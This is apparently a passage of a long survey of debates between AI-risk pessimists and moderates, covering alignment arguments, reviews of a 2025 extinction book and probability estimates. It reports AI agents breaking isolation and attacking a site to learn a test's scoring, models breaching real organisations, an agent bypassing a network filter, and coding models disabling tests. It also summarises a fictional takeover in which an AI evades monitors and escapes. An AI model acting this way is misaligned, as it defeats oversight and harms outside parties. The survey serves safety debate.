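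Turner asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. He knew of no evidence from inside such models that would justify confidence in that claim, and he thought success in steering a model's behaviour was real evidence about its motives. This was a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's side, which couldn't look inside the models either. Another participant accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the argument was about whether powerful AIs would care about them robustly. That participant would become more hopeful if developers could make models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) without separate input and output filters.

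One commenter argued that better models offer only limited reassurance, because training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the data. As an AI learns more about the world, human values become easier to pick out within what it knows, but so does every other goal. Training would favour the intended goal only if it were simpler than its rivals, and GPT-4's moral fluency doesn't show that it is. The same commenter thought the success of language models suggested that pure prediction is a relatively simple goal, but that it was unclear whether training would favour it over a deceptive one.

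Barnett was therefore right that MIRI had presented specifying goals as a serious difficulty of its own, and that GPT-4 had made it look easier. But as Yudkowsky and Soares said, their main argument had never depended on that difficulty. A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly. He restated it more simply, saying that models usually do what people mean rather than pushing literal instructions to catastrophic extremes, as older thought experiments imagined.

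### Pope and Turner

Pope had made a broader case that March, after watching Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless*. According to the *Full Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that "this thing alone cannot end the world", but that some of the money pouring into AI would "end up actually accomplishing something". Pope thought optimists rarely engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments, so in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* he went through the interview claim by claim.

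Yudkowsky often says that human-like minds are a tiny part of the vast range of possible minds. Pope replied that developers don't draw minds at random from that range. They can build powerful AIs only with learning methods that work in practice, and the best of these resemble the brain's, with a lot of learning by prediction and less by reward. He also disputed Yudkowsky's comparison with computer security and rocketry, where one overlooked weakness can ruin everything, because neural networks often tolerate changes that would destroy a rocket. Pope also criticised the analogy with evolution, as part of the dispute over the sharp left turn.

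In the comments, Yudkowsky said the post was long and asked Pope to choose his strongest point for a reply. One reader complained that Yudkowsky was dismissing a critic who had done the work people always ask critics to do. Another thought offering to answer one point was better than ignoring the post, since nobody can reply to everyone.

In his October 2023 debate with Shapira, Pope took the stronger position that present methods had basically solved alignment. The resemblance between training and learning in the brain makes an alien mind less likely, but it can't support that claim, because people also learn by prediction and reward and some of them become tyrants.

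Pope did persuade Turner. In his 2026 debate with Shapira, Turner recalled that in late 2021 he had put the chance of doom at about 80% or 85% if people developed AGI, and had shared most of Yudkowsky's worldview. Early the next year he met Pope at Oregon State University, where both were studying. Pope sent him long documents that he found far-fetched at first but later thought identified real confusions in the case for doom. So Turner began to change his mind before ChatGPT or GPT-4 came out, more because of arguments about learning than because of the models' good behaviour.

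Someone can be confident in the technical work on alignment without thinking the danger is low. Turner told Shapira that technical alignment had gone "pretty awesome", and that Yudkowsky had been wrong on some points without acknowledging it. But he had recently resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he thought people were developing AI too quickly. He now puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, slightly higher than the 22% Christiano gave for AI takeover in 2023, though the two estimates don't measure the same thing.

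Shapira, who calls his own views Yudkowskian, pressed Turner on the basis for his optimism. Turner accepts that a superintelligence could kill everyone, so he has to expect developers to keep alignment intact at every stage until they build one. Turner agreed that he expected a safe result, but said he "wouldn't call what we're doing safe development". Shapira takes success on today's models to show that alignment has held through the first stages. The two men disagree about how strongly this bears on later ones.

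### Must a safe AI want what people want?

The pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to produce a tangle of alien drives that happen to earn high rewards in training. In his 2025 talk on human-likeness in AI safety, Carlsmith said he wasn't sure. He argued that an AI first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so human-like ideas are at least available to shape its preferences and the character it presents. Ngo and Turner had already pointed out that natural selection had nothing similar to work with.

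Training won't necessarily use human ideas just because they are available to an AI. An AI might represent honesty much as people do and still aim for high scores. The meaning of "alien" is also somewhat unclear here, since an AI could have recognisably human concepts but combine or weigh them in ways no person would.

Carlsmith also questioned whether safety requires human-like motives. The pessimists' argument assumes that an AI with alien drives will take over the world and remake it to suit those drives. On Carlsmith's view, developers mainly need an AI that refuses to seize power in the situations it faces. Such an AI could have tastes people find bizarre, and a world designed entirely around those tastes might be worthless to us, but the AI would never try to build that world. People do something similar when they work honestly for an employer whose aims they don't share.

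This is less demanding than giving an AI the right values, and it resembles Karnofsky's requirement that an AI reliably avoid obviously unintended and dangerous actions. Human-like motives wouldn't be enough, since people often abuse unchecked power. But the refusal has to last however a superintelligence reasons about it, and Soares expects that it won't. So the argument weakens the claim that strange motives are fatal in themselves, but it doesn't show that developers can make the refusal last.

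### Two different objects

Hubinger, of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though with some problems. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The two statements are consistent because the first is about current models and the second is about a superintelligence, and this distinction explains much of the dispute.

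*Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (Byrnes, 2026) describes two camps. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are on a direct path to a scheming superintelligence that isn't even slightly nice, unless somebody invents new alignment techniques. Almost everyone who studies language models is in the other camp. Some of them worry a lot about scheming, but they expect it to come from careless programmers, malicious users or races between companies. They worry at least as much about other dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or helps a dictator hold power.

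Byrnes thinks both camps have good reasons. Someone who thinks carefully about the properties a superintelligence would need to outthink humanity will find grounds to expect it to be ruthless by default, while someone who looks closely at how today's language models learn and behave will find grounds to doubt that they are heading that way.

An earlier LessWrong commenter thought people who count language models' behaviour against the pessimists often slip from talking about these models to talking about the agents in the classic arguments, which can pursue goals far better than people can. People disagree about whether present training methods will ever produce such an agent. That is a question about how intelligence works, and findings about chatbots don't settle it. The same objection applies in the other direction, because conclusions about an ideal agent are weak evidence about a language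 model until someone shows that training turns language models into such agents. Byrnes argued, in discussing the sharp left turn, that this could happen if AIs came to learn mostly from their own trials.

If a weak AI will behave well whatever its aims, its good behaviour is poor evidence about those aims, and pessimists can discount every success. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that the case for extinction offers parables where it should offer evidence. Pessimists can answer that failures are more informative than successes, because keeping a weak AI within its instructions is easier than doing the same with a strong one. Developers who fail at the easier task have little reason to expect to succeed at the harder one.

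### AI agents outside their limits

One such failure in 2026 was the July break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

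Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations, in some cases as early as April, during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot.

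The AI Security Institute gave the most useful numbers, because it ran different models through the same simulation. *The Next Web*, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), reported that an early version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off during the test. The figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness to break the rules. That would still be bad news, because the same willingness does more harm in a more capable model.

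On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These events count against Pope's 2023 claim that alignment was basically solved, and less clearly against Barnett's. Agents that break into a website to learn how a test scores them have probably understood the task and pursued the score anyway, unlike a genie that misreads a wish. This does look like the gap Yudkowsky insisted on between knowing what people want and wanting it too, at least if the agents knew what they were not allowed to do. In Anthropic's cases, staff had set up the tests wrongly, so the models may not have known that the targets were real. Those cases fit the moderates' expectation that trouble will come through carelessness.

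Christiano's account of how present training leads models to cheat for high scores fits what METR found. He treats the cheating as a serious problem and explains it without a superintelligence with alien drives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of development. So people who give humanity fairly good odds also treated the year's events as a reason to slow down. OpenAI's pauses and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra show that a company will sometimes act on such warnings.

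In 2021, Yudkowsky told Shah a story in which developers who saw a warning sign like this could only make the symptom disappear. Christiano expected researchers to learn from small failures and fix some of the causes. OpenAI could tell whether retraining had fixed the cause or only removed the symptom by testing the retrained model on kinds of task that the retraining didn't cover, and in conditions where the model has no sign that anyone is watching.

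## How did moderates review the 2025 book that predicts extinction?

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, for readers new to the arguments about alignment. Moderates reviewed it within weeks, and people at MIRI answered several of the reviews. Most reviewers agreed that trying to build superintelligence is seriously dangerous, but few thought the authors had shown that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

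### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that developers grow an AI more than they design it, so nobody understands the result well enough to choose its values. Training for general ability, they argue, then gives the AI goals of its own, which probably won't be the ones its developers intended. Their main comparison is with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but have no calories.

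The book illustrates the drift with Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Alexander went through the versions in his review on Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest one, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with it all day. In more complicated versions, Mink comes to prefer artificial chat partners, or finds that meaningless strings of text please it more than conversation does. In the strangest version, it likes angry partners best, which the authors think is no odder than a peacock's tail.

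Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the AI would have reason to remove people even if it bore them no malice, because power helps with almost any goal. They don't claim to know how it would win, and compare people to the Aztecs facing guns. The middle of the book is a story about one way it might happen. A company called Galvanic sets its AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours on all its chips. During the run, Sable finds a way of thinking that the company's monitors can't follow. It gets copies of itself out, collects money and helpers, and releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but causes cancers a month later. People give Sable more and more computing power to find cures, until it no longer needs people.

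Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every country has to stop building more powerful AI. They want a treaty under which an international body monitors anyone who holds more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. The largest training runs use tens of thousands. The treaty would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient and powerful, and its members would bomb a rogue state's data centres if necessary, even if that state threatened nuclear war. They expect the ban to last for decades. Alexander says they only hint at what people should do in that time, which may include making some humans more intelligent and having them work on AI safety.

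In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, wrote that the authors defend three claims: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. She wrote that they mostly assume that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Piper found the first claim convincing, but she finished the book as unsure as before about whether developers can shape what an AI wants.

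### How certain is extinction?

Alexander puts his own chance of disaster below 25% and guesses that MIRI's is around 95% to 99%. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement who reviewed the book on X, gives a range of 1% to 10%, depending on what one counts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Peter Wildeford also thought the authors overconfident, but he called the book "a much-needed missing piece" because most people aren't worried enough.

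Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, gave the most explicit estimate of the risk. The blogger listed five ways humanity might avoid extinction and multiplied together the chances that each would fail. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quoted the estimate at length in his reply.

| Way out | Chance that it works if the earlier ones don't | Chance that disaster is still coming |
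| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| An AI fails in a frightening way and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog was horrified by his own estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, which he thinks makes a reader much more likely to die that way than in a car accident. He estimated another 8% chance of disaster from people misusing AI.

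Harms replied that this was an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone who splits an event into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely. Splitting can also make an event look likely. A 1% risk of disaster may sound reasonable for each year of the coming century, but it implies a 63% chance over the whole century.

His more specific complaint was that Bentham's Bulldog hadn't adjusted the later rows enough for the failures in the earlier ones. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than it looked, and several of the "better methods" are more training of the same sort. If the third figure falls from 70% to 40% for this reason, and the fourth from 60% to 30%, the chance of disaster more than triples, to about 9%.

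Harms also argued that some of this optimism supports the authors. A ban on superintelligence, whether before anyone builds it or after a frightening failure, is what they ask for. Without the first and fourth rows, Bentham's Bulldog's figure is about 7%, still far from near-certainty, so most of the disagreement must be in the two rows about alignment.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, similarly objected that the Sable story strings together one improbable event after another. Mowshowitz answered that the story shows one path among many, and that Sable keeps backup plans for when a move fails. This is a good answer to Marcus, because the events he calls improbable are moves in a single plot. It works less well against Bentham's Bulldog, because most of his rows describe conditions that any takeover would have to meet. Harms did name some disasters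 that don't fit the rows, such as people gradually losing control of the economy to AIs that outcompete them.

Harms granted that it was fair to call Yudkowsky overconfident, and said that some people at MIRI, including himself, are more optimistic. He also thought a non-expert would be mistaken to finish the book as pessimistic as its authors, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from one short introduction. He said the authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding them. That may be a good reason for their pessimism, but it gives readers no way to check whether near-certainty is justified.

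### Does the case need a sudden leap in ability?

The longest argument was over an objection in *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depends on a fast takeoff, which they barely introduce and never defend. They say humanity gets only one real test, which she thought made sense only if today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything useful. If AI improves continuously, she wrote, people will have more than one shot. Yudkowsky, who had seen an earlier version, told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

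Harms took Yudkowsky's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, whose title uses the book's initials. He restated Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. People already have spacecraft and a lot of knowledge that would help them deflect it, but they would still get only one attempt. He agreed that a long, slow period for studying weaker AIs would be good.

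He added that continuous progress can be very fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters Alexander worked with, extends present trends and ends in an explosion of self-improvement. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares also deliberately wrote a story in which Sable can't improve itself very much until it has already won.

In the comments, Collier accepted that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. She still thought the authors needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it, since Sable seems to wake up overnight with new abilities and a new desire to escape.

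Another commenter replied that she had several details wrong. Galvanic's engineers, not Sable itself, had designed it to reason in numbers instead of words, and the book says that real AIs had thought about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. The leap came from three technical advances, which the commenter considered about normal for a new generation of models. A third participant thought her point still held, because during the run Sable does develop a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats the monitors. In a more gradual story, those two things might not happen at once.

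Alexander had the same trouble with the plot. Sable's power comes from a "parallel scaling" technique that lets it think much better on more chips, and he wrote that the authors seemed to have invented a technology that justified exactly the ways they differ from moderates. He thought they should defend the technique if they consider it likely, and he couldn't see why they had used it otherwise. Bensinger explained in his reply to MacAskill that they had based the sixteen-hour run on OpenAI's model o3, which had recently done much better than earlier models on a test of unfamiliar puzzles. He called the story a slow takeoff, in which AI stalls at around human level.

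Bensinger made his best argument without Sable, by imagining a ruler who feels safe from his general because he gives the general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it is large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's loyalty before that day is weak evidence of his loyalty afterwards.

A dangerous first test doesn't require a leap in ability. But whether an AI takeover would succeed also depends on the defenses it faces, and Collier and Shlegeris both made a point of this kind. Collier denied that there is some level of intelligence at which any AI can take over. She expected a wide range in which AIs surpass human experts but still can't defeat humanity on their own, and biologists had told her that the engineering in takeover scenarios would take many slow experiments. Shlegeris thought the world would have changed a lot by the time anyone built a superintelligence,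 because AI would have kept improving until then.

The authors don't need a leap to show that superintelligence is dangerous. To show that it is nearly certain to kill everyone, they also need to show that whatever people learn and build in the intervening years will be far too little. Collier thought they had relied on adjectives to settle this, calling safeguards "shallow" and abilities "deep". The commenter who had corrected her pointed to the book's examples, such as models that refused to give drug recipes in English but were easier to persuade in Portuguese. These examples are good evidence that safeguards often fail the first time, but they don't show how many such failures would remain after years of finding and repairing them.

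### Evolution and today's chatbots

Reviewers disagreed with one another most plainly about the evolution analogy. Alexander thought the authors had done a "remarkably good job" with it, and Transformer's *Book Review* called their analogies elegant. MacAskill thought the comparison was bad because engineers, unlike natural selection, can test an AI in many situations. Bentham's Bulldog made much the same objection, which Pope had raised in the dispute over the sharp left turn.

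Harms and Bensinger replied that the authors use evolution as an illustration and don't base their argument on it. Their online supplement makes the argument without evolution, using an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to want to move its arm smoothly, get approving looks or see bright colours. Any of these desires would produce a red barn in training, so its trainers couldn't tell from the barn which one it has.

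Developers could try to separate these motives by training the AI in more situations, and Harms agreed that this ability to plan ahead is a real advantage over evolution. But he doubted that companies were using it, or that they could train for technologies that don't exist yet, such as a digital copy of a person that edits itself until all it wants to do is accounting. A language model's training doesn't cover how to treat such a being.

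Collier complained that the authors had learned nothing from chatbots. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions around 2006, when he expected programmers to write AIs by hand. Modern AIs learn from human writing, and she thought their misbehaviour looked quite human. The authors cite Sydney, the personality of an early Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and became enraged when it failed. She answered that developers had since largely fixed this, as open hostility was vanishingly rare even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

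Harms didn't think Sydney's behaviour was human, and he listed newer failures, including chatbots that encourage delusions and coding models that quietly disable the tests their programs should pass. He offered to bet that alignment researchers, if surveyed, wouldn't say alignment is solved even for present models. He also reported that Yudkowsky used to warn about an AI that shared nearly all human values but left out, say, music, and now thinks developers' methods are too crude to come that close.

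Transformer's reviewer accepted that a superintelligence would have strange goals, but didn't see why those goals had to end in extermination, since humans keep monkeys around. Piper found the step from strange goals to extermination convincing, because an AI could kill everyone merely by using up the oxygen or producing too much waste heat. A commenter on Transformer's review added that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect. That supports the book's argument about the danger to other species, though humans have not wiped out all monkeys.

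### Would AIs help with alignment in time?

MacAskill's main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the period he considers decisive, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He thinks people would first align AIs slightly weaker than AGI, then use those to help align AGI, and continue this way up to strong superintelligence. Other reviewers relied on the same hope, and Mowshowitz, who recommended the book highly, partly shared it. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's. Mowshowitz called the time AIs have actually spent in between "a major source of hope", though he expected that period to last years, not decades.

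Bensinger expected almost nothing from this period if companies kept racing. In his account, researchers can patch one misbehaviour after another but rarely find the causes. An AI too weak to notice its own misaligned aims is probably also too weak to find their causes.

Bentham's Bulldog suggested relying on "oracles", systems that answer questions but make no plans. Harms replied that companies are making their chatbots act more and more independently. Piper thought most intelligent disagreement with the authors was about whether AI would have plans of its own, since many people instead picture a much better ChatGPT. She pointed out that companies are openly trying to build more than a better chatbot, though she guessed they would fall short of general superintelligence.

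The reviewers also discussed an argument that Yudkowsky had made on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, though both are human and, he thinks, honest, so he doubted they would do better at judging advice from aliens who might be lying. Bentham's Bulldog found this unserious because he thought the dispute was about how fast AI would improve. Harms pointed out that Yudkowsky had meant their dispute over alignment, which makes the comparison much closer to the judgement people would have to make.

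MacAskill was also hopeful because an imperfectly aligned AI that disliked risk might accept a safe deal with people, much as an employee accepts a salary, instead of gambling on a takeover. Bensinger answered that taking control is sometimes the cautious choice. For example, people might next build a bolder AI that could endanger the first one.

### What follows for a worldwide ban

Alexander thought the proposed treaty suited the authors' beliefs and more or less copied how the world handles nuclear weapons. He wanted fewer pages on inspections and more on how to get the major powers to agree. Transformer called the measures draconian and thought the authors hadn't explained why milder ones would fail, but it agreed that companies must stop at some point until somebody knows how to make advanced AI safe. Shlegeris praised the first two parts of the book as the best explanation of the danger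 for a general audience, but said he would advise readers to skip the third. Another reviewer, Thane Ruthenis, thought the third part was strong and the first two were weak.

Collier wrote that more mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies can't be carried out, and would "tank the global economy" if they were. Harms replied that eight of the chips cost over $200,000, so few people own that many, and that everyone could keep using the AI tools they already have. He accepted that people would miss out on whatever the next generation of AI would have earned. A contributor to the online supplement added that the rules would probably also cover some powerful personal machines sold for AI work.

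MacAskill thought a ban extremely unlikely. If it stopped only the leading companies, he argued, others would catch up and make a later race more crowded. He also feared that the proposal would distract people from more practical measures. He had recently tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. The person took the danger seriously but refused because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered hopeless.

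Bensinger read the review as a call for governments to sit back while companies raced, and wrote a long reply calling that reckless. Oliver Habryka and Shlegeris told him he had misunderstood. MacAskill then said in the comments that he favours government monitoring of computing power and wants ways to slow the period when AIs rapidly improve themselves. He is unsure whether slowing AI today would help, and leans slightly towards thinking faster progress now is good, partly because it would alert society sooner. Bensinger added notes to his post directing readers to the corrections. He said he would have felt far better about the review if it had contained one sentence in favour of being able to slow AI down later.

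The remaining disagreement depends less on the size of the risk than it seems to. Suppose a campaign for a ban has a 5% chance of success and a ban would remove all the risk, while the same effort spent on smaller measures would cut the risk by a third. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reduce it to 9.5% by campaigning or to about 6.7% with the smaller measures. The smaller measures are also better for someone who puts the risk at 95%. The campaign is better if the smaller measures would remove only a hundredth of the risk, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Mowshowitz made the same point without numbers when he wrote that people who think lesser changes can achieve more should say so and pursue them while supporting the larger request. The size of the risk matters more for deciding how much anyone should sacrifice to reduce it.

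Piper rejected the authors' certainty but still wanted governments to forbid superintelligence. She wrote that if she were running for president, she would say "No company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs". She doubted that the world would agree to a ban before it had proof of the danger.

In a later conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger said that agreement on questions like whether a halt would be good in principle mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much worse. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre their book on the stronger claim, so it was reasonable for MacAskill to respond to it. MacAskill noted that MIRI considers present work useful but insufficient, and ended by asking how anyone could be so sure it would remain insufficient, even with help from AIs and whatever extra time people can buy, as to conclude that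 only a global moratorium would make a difference. He still didn't see the case for that, and said he was unlikely to reply again.

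## Why did the debates so often stall?

MacAskill's decision to stop replying was a typical ending. In 2021 Yudkowsky ran out of energy before he had fully answered Shah, and a year later Christiano and Alfour ran out of time. Fatigue explains why a single conversation stops, but not why the same people still can't persuade each other when they return to the question years later with far more evidence. For that, participants and readers have blamed the debaters' standards of evidence, arithmetic and vocabulary, and the settings in which they argued.

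### Predictions or worked examples

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed AI capability gains in September 2021, they got stuck on how science works. Yudkowsky's picture of a capable mind draws on expected utility theory, in which an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Ngo asked what the theory had predicted in advance. If a theory only explains what people already knew, its supporters have never risked being wrong. Yudkowsky answered that people learn a deep theory by working through examples.

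A student who has solved enough problems in thermodynamics can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part. Physicists trust thermodynamics because it also makes predictions that anyone can check. For example, no engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn more than 40% of that heat into work, and nobody has built one that does. Yudkowsky's theory gives no such figure for an AI that somebody might train next year.

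In an interview the following March, Ngo told Filan that he, Shah and several others had tried hard to work out exactly what Yudkowsky was arguing about utility functions, the values an agent assigns to outcomes, and had "basically failed". He had come to think that current theory did not allow a precise argument. He thought Yudkowsky was using utility functions to point towards a later theory of intelligence, parts of which Yudkowsky could describe but not yet make rigorous.

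Ngo didn't think this made the ideas worthless. He had similarly defended his own use of the word "intelligence", saying that people began the industrial revolution without a precise concept of energy. But he doubted that Yudkowsky's claims about vastly superhuman AIs also apply to an AI that is only somewhat better than people at research. He compared reasoning about ideally rational minds to designing a train by thinking about a train that approaches the speed of light.

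The interview also suggests that the search for cruxes went badly because Yudkowsky's views support each other. Ngo said he had underestimated how far Yudkowsky's views on intelligence, agency and self-improvement all depend on a few deep abstractions that fit together. A crux is a single claim, and a good objection to one claim will barely move someone with such a set of views, who will think the objector has missed the larger picture. In the later conversation, Ngo asked how they should proceed at all, since Yudkowsky thought it would be the wrong move to directly explain his model of how chimpanzees and humans differ.

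Even so, Ngo and Yudkowsky could agree on a piece of evidence. Ngo asked whether GPT-3's memorised shallow patterns supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said they were some evidence for Amodei's view, which seemed to him close to Christiano's. He later made a similar concession to Christiano about EfficientZero.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman relied on data from AI Impacts, a research group that had searched the history of technology for big jumps. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case even among those jumps, but the biggest gains in destructive power per dollar came later, with the hydrogen bomb. Game ratings and benchmark scores had risen quite continuously. Yudkowsky could accept all of these trends because he expected the jump to come at the end.

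The two sides often interpret a graph the same way but disagree about whether it is evidence about AIs unlike those it plots, and Yudkowsky's theory is mostly about such AIs. This is also why he and Christiano had so much trouble finding a bet. Of all the explanations, this one has the most support in the record, because the disagreement returns whenever the subject changes from present systems to future ones.

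### Six steps to 5%

Soares has a different objection, to how moderates reach their probability estimates. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AIs that combine advanced abilities with planning and an understanding of how to gain and keep power. It split the route to disaster into six conditions and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold.

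| Condition | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such AIs at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the misaligned ones seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
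| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned". He agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number was much too low and gave his own estimate as at least 77%.

He also objected that multiplying so many moderate probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely, the complaint that Harms later made about Bentham's Bulldog's estimate.

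A long list of steps can also make disaster look likely. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance, the chance of survival works out to 26% and the chance of disaster to 74%. A reader of a different essay, which listed gaps in the case for catastrophe, suggested listing the obstacles to a good outcome in this way. The reader, who put the risk at about 80%, thought the resulting list might make disaster look overwhelmingly likely. Someone who tries both lists and gets 5% from one and 74% from the other holds contradictory beliefs and has to revise some of the numbers.

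Multiplying probabilities explains less of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates than it might seem to. Carlsmith's six probabilities have a geometric mean of about 61%, while Soares would need a mean of about 96% to reach 77% in six steps. Different dates for AGI can't account for the gap, because Carlsmith's total would be only 8% even if he were certain of the first condition. For splitting the question into steps to explain the gap, it would have to have lowered his answers at nearly every step.

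Other moderates reach low estimates without multiplying probabilities. Christiano got his 22% by adding the probabilities of two kinds of takeover. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% about a year after the report, so the six steps had not determined his answer.

Splitting the argument into conditions also made it easier for Soares and Carlsmith to debate. Soares could say which condition he disputed, and Carlsmith replied to his comments one at a time in the same document. Very few passages in the chat logs are as easy to follow. The method probably pushes careful people towards low overall probabilities, but most of the disagreement is over how hard alignment is, which both would have to estimate under any method.

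### One word, different tasks

Two people can disagree about whether alignment is feasible while picturing very different tasks. In the 2022 interview, Ngo said that by an "aligned" AI he roughly means an obedient one, which follows the intention behind an instruction and then waits for the next. By "misaligned" he means an AI that seeks power, so one that disobeys but doesn't seek power is neither. Yudkowsky mostly has in mind a system strong enough to carry out a pivotal act.

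Ngo also thought "pivotal act" was something of a misnomer, because it suggested that one group had to end the dangerous period with a single action. He and Yudkowsky both wanted that period to end, but Ngo pictured governments and researchers handling the problem as they came to see its scale, partly with the help of AIs that do alignment research.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also had trouble with the word "continuous". Christiano asked why a self-contained civilisation of AIs would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. A reader of the log thought they were talking past each other because neither had proposed a mathematical model with the features both cared about. Progress can be continuous and still go "whoosh", as in Christiano's own example, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

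Yudkowsky's way of arguing made misunderstandings harder to correct. He suited his arguments to the listener, so he reasonably asked people to report only what he said in reply. But this leaves readers with dozens of replies and no agreed statement of the position behind them. An opponent who restates that position to check their understanding is doing what he asked people to avoid.

Yudkowsky stated his case more fully in his 2022 list, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," but the clearer wording didn't bring agreement. Christiano accepted much of the list and rejected its conclusion. Agreeing on an exact test for slow takeoff hadn't ended the dispute over takeoff speeds in 2021 either. Vagueness wastes a lot of time, and Soares and Christiano accused each other of it in the dispute over the sharp left turn. But removing it usually just shows the debaters more exactly where they disagree.

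### Live argument and paid jobs

Alexander challenged Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the risk from AI, to an in-person debate. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he agreed with Pinker that such debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He said he hadn't proposed it to seek truth, and joked that California law forbids duels. Podcasters and debating societies offered to host it before Pinker had answered. A debate with an audience rewards whoever makes the other look foolish, so both speakers have a reason not to concede anything.

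The 2021 chats had no live audience, though the participants expected MIRI to publish them. The logs were long and hard to follow, and one forum reader recommended a comment exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky to people who had given up on reading them. Christiano was visibly frustrated in that exchange too. The olympiad bet also grew out of a comment thread. Commenters have time to look things up, as Christiano did with the old exam papers.

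Live conversation also has advantages. Ngo and Yudkowsky found a crux in sixteen minutes, and Shulman shifted Yudkowsky's view by mentioning the chip supply chain. Ngo's disagreement is also clearer in his live interview with Filan than in the logs. Filan repeatedly restated Ngo's view in his own words, and Ngo confirmed or corrected him. Filan wasn't trying to win, which may have mattered more than the live format.

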